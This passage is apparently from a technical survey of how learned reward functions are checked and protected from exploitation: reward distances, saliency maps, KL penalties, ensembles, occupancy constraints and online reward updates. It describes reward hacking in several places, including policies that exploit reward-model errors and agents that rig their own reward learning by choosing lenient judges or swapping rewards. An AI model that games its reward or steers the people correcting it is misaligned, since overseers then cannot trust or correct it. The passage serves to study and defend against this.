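EPIC's random draws can also pair states that could never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward is unreliable on such inputs, and proposes a distance that uses the environment's actual dynamics. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also use the dynamics, and they cancel differences in how reward is split between an action's possible outcomes. Their distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, which is the most harm that optimising one reward can do under the other. They show that EPIC provides neither bound under their definition of regret. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with data that contain only a few of the possible transitions.

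All these methods need a second reward function to compare with. If designers could compute the intended reward for any transition, they would rarely need a network, so distances between reward functions are mainly useful in benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing networks trained by different methods and trusting the largest group that agree, but those networks can share errors. The common alternative is to train an agent with the network and ask people to judge its behavior. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this test relies on the same human approval as the training, so the two tend to fail together.

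### Inspecting what a score depends on

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect the output. Designers can make one by covering each patch of an image in turn and recording how far the score falls. In the toy network from the first section, covering the flames lowers the reward from 1.2 to −0.6, so the map highlights them. If covering the ring of stones lowered the score more, the designers would know that the network had learned the wrong cue.

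*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) used saliency maps to look for such faults. It found that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment, and that existing interpretability methods often highlighted irrelevant changes in the reward. This is likely in part because a reward can vary from step to step, as it does under shaping, without affecting which behaviour is best. A saliency map also locates the evidence without showing whether it is genuine, so it would highlight the painted flames in a picture of a fire.

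Newer work mostly changes the network's input or design. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested language reward models on reworded inputs. Language models trained with more robust reward models won up to 59% of comparisons against those trained with a standard one, where 50% would mean no difference. A similar test changed the instructions given to Robometer and showed that its scores were insensitive to which drawer it was judging. Kim and colleagues also mention reward models that combine several separate ratings or write a critique before scoring. People can read these ratings and critiques, but a critique may not be the real cause of the score.

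*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) examines the policy's internal activity. In one example, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy's internal activity differed visibly between eight responses that exploited the reward and eight normal ones. This difference could become a useful way to detect such exploitation, but sixteen responses are too few to show how often it would fail.

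### KL penalties and early stopping

When a check misses an error, designers can still limit how far training exploits it. One way is the KL penalty from the section on optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates its effect with five possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
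| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The network is nearly right about the three common outputs and badly wrong about the two rare ones. Applying the reweighting formula with a weaker and weaker penalty gives:

| Penalty β | Average network score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
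| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

A moderate penalty more than doubles the true reward, because it lets the policy move from a to c but keeps it from moving to d or e. The penalty does not give this protection when the network misjudges common behaviour. A second network in the same example wrongly scores a at 0.90 but scores the other outputs roughly correctly. Training on its scores lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.26 with β = 0.5 and to 0.09 with β = 0.05.

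The right strength for a KL penalty is hard to know in advance. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports four training runs that combined two network designs with two settings of the learning rate and KL penalty. Two ended in reward hacking. In one, the model answered every question with exclamation marks, and in the other, its hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%.

Early stopping limits change in a similar way, and Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave no more true reward than stopping early at the same distance. But the network's score keeps rising after true quality has peaked, so designers can't rely on it to decide when to stop. They need people to judge samples during training, and those samples should include the ones the network scores highest. If one clip in 1,000 shows a sunset and gets the top score, a random sample will probably miss it, but checking the top-scoring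 clip will find it.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) makes the same objection to comparing average rewards and compares the whole distribution of scores instead. For best-of-n sampling, *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a set of audited answers to estimate how true quality changes with score rank. If the top-ranked answers are no longer the best, the system draws fewer candidates.

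### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble consists of several reward networks, usually trained on the same data from different random starting points. On unfamiliar inputs they tend to disagree, and designers can treat disagreement as a warning. The agent then receives a cautious score, either the lowest in the ensemble or:

reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

Here λ sets how strongly disagreement counts against a behaviour. Suppose five campfire networks score three situations:

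| Situation | Five scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fire | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.16 | 1.0 |
| Sunset | 11, −1.0, −1.2, −0.9, −1.1 | 1.36 | −1.2 |
| Picture of a fire | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.16 | 1.0 |

One of the five networks scores the sunset far too high, which raises the sunset's average score above the real fire's. Using the lowest score instead of the average removes this error. Both methods fail on the picture because all five networks receive the same misleading features.

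*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested cautious scores in an artificial setting like that of Gao and colleagues, with a large reward model as the true reward. With best-of-n, the cautious scores practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved results by up to 70%. With PPO, they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. These results held even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

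Random label errors are an easy test for an ensemble of reward networks because they affect each network differently. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found errors that every network in an ensemble shared, so ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Ensembles did better when their networks had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in their final training.

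The networks in an ensemble share errors because they share data, judges and often a base model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives the example of length. Users tend to prefer long answers, and reward models learn this preference, so a sixth network trained on the same data would favor long answers too. Lowering the score when the networks disagree can also discourage the agent from using an unfamiliar but better method, such as a new way to light a fire.

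### Limits on where the agent goes

A KL penalty usually applies to actions, and one unusual action can take the agent to an unusual place. Suppose each episode of 1,000 steps begins at a fork, and 1% of the time the starting policy takes the path to a ridge with a view of the sunset. A new policy always takes that path and then stands still, as the starting policy would have done there. Its KL penalty is log(1/0.01) = 4.6 at the fork and zero afterwards, but it receives the sunset reward for the rest of the episode.

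Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalise changes in occupancy instead, meaning the share of time that the agent spends in each situation. They measure the change with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = sum of (new share² / old share) − 1

If the agent's time on the ridge rises from 1% to 100%, the χ² divergence is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, and the penalty applies to the whole episode.

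This divergence limits how much harm a faulty network can do. Let r be the correlation between the network's scores and the intended reward over the starting policy's behaviour, and measure both in standard deviations. For any new policy:

gain in intended reward ≥ r × gain in network score − √(1 − r²) × √χ²

With r = 0.8 and a gain of 1 in the network's score, the intended reward must rise by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 if χ² is 1, but could fall by as much as 0.4 if χ² is 4. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising differences in occupancy prevented reward hacking better than penalising differences in actions in four realistic settings, including chatbot training.

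The method needs a starting policy that already behaves tolerably. If the campfire agent has never lit a fire, the old share of time by a fire is zero, so χ² is infinite for any new policy that spends time by one, and the penalty rules out the behavior the designers want. With camera images, almost every observation is unique, so designers also have to estimate the shares, and the estimates can be wrong.

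### Fresh judgements

All these limits leave the network's errors in place, but updating the network can remove them. As the agent learns, people judge its latest behaviour and the network trains on their answers, which directs their effort to the errors that the agent is exploiting. If the starting policy produces one sunset in 1,000 clips, judges will see 500 in the same number of clips once the agent spends half its time watching sunsets. The comparison loss described earlier also corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

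There is direct evidence for updating reward networks with new judgements during training. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all comparisons at the start, and agents in Atari games hacked the reward after the networks were frozen. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* retrained language reward models over several rounds and found that overoptimisation generally decreased, though each round helped less than the one before. New judgements still cannot correct mistakes the judges miss, such as when a robot hand only appears to hold an object, and they arrive after the agent has acted.

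### When the agent can steer the updates

Updating the reward function creates a new problem if the agent's success is measured by the version it ends up with. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. Becoming a banker earns 10 under the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor reward function. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it does best to ask its mother. It then learns nothing from her answer, because it chose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask.

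The child would ask the mother even if doing so lost it 1 point under both rewards, because it would still get 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. It accepts a loss under every reward it might have, just to end up with the easier one.

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions against this. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the average reward function that it expects to learn. It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be correct, and the agent's history is only evidence about which environment it is in:

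P(reward function | history) = sum over environments of P(reward function | environment) × P(environment | history)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Suppose the parents answer independently, and each is equally likely to say either career. Asking either parent then gives a 50% chance of each reward, so the process is unriggable. But in an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child that asks its mother becomes certain of the banker reward, so the formula requires that reward to have a probability of 1. A child that asks its father becomes certain of the doctor reward, so the formula requires the banker reward to have a probability of 0. The probability can't be both 1 and 0 in the same environment, so the process is influenceable. If the parents always agree, there is no conflict and asking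 is ordinary learning.

An influenceable process can go badly wrong even if it is unriggable. In another example, an agent is supposed to win at chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays as white or black. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the reward functions, so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of being selected, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

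The researchers tested the career example in a small grid world, where each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward and the mother's answer counts as correct. A standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, and if it asked neither, it used the average of the two rewards. The other agent used the reward it would have learned by going straight to its mother, whatever it actually did. This counterfactual method, described in the section on tampering, makes the learning process uninfluenceable.

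| Parents' answers | Standard agent | True reward | Counterfactual agent | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks mother, becomes a banker | 9.5 | Becomes a banker at once | 9.9 |
| Known: both "doctor" | Asks nobody, becomes a banker | −0.1 | Becomes a doctor at once | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | Asks father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks mother | 5.0 |
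| Unknown but always the same | Asks father | 5.2 | Asks father | 5.2 |

In the second row, the standard agent already knows what both parents would say and avoids asking, because half the banker reward is worth more to it than the full doctor reward. A campfire agent could similarly light fires only when a lenient judge is on duty.

Only an agent that plans for the reward function it will have later has this incentive. The incentive is weaker in the usual training from comparisons, because the current network scores each clip and the agent gets no extra reward for changing the next version. Training can still reinforce behaviour that happens to mislead the judges. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that any process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers must settle much more in advance, including what counts as a parent and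 what counts as asking. They must therefore choose between leaving errors in place and giving a capable agent a way to influence the corrections.

The table shows how each method applies to the errors described so far. None of the methods prevents an agent from learning the wrong goal from correct rewards, because that error is in the policy.

| Method | Can catch or limit | Cannot catch or limit |
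|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Errors that are common in the test pairs | Rare errors with very high scores; mistakes that the judges make in both training and testing |
| Distance from a reference reward | Any difference on the transitions compared, before training | Errors elsewhere; errors in the reference itself |
| Saliency maps and altered inputs | Reliance on a cue that somebody thinks to look for | Unsuspected cues; convincing fakes |
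| KL penalty or early stopping | High scores for behaviour that the starting policy rarely shows | High scores for bad behaviour that is already common |
| Cautious ensemble | Errors on which the networks disagree | Errors from shared data, judges or pretraining; altered observations |
| Occupancy constraint | Long stays in unusual situations, even if few actions lead there | Errors in familiar situations |
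| Fresh judgements | Exploits that the judges notice | Exploits that they cannot see; harm already done; an agent that influences the judges |
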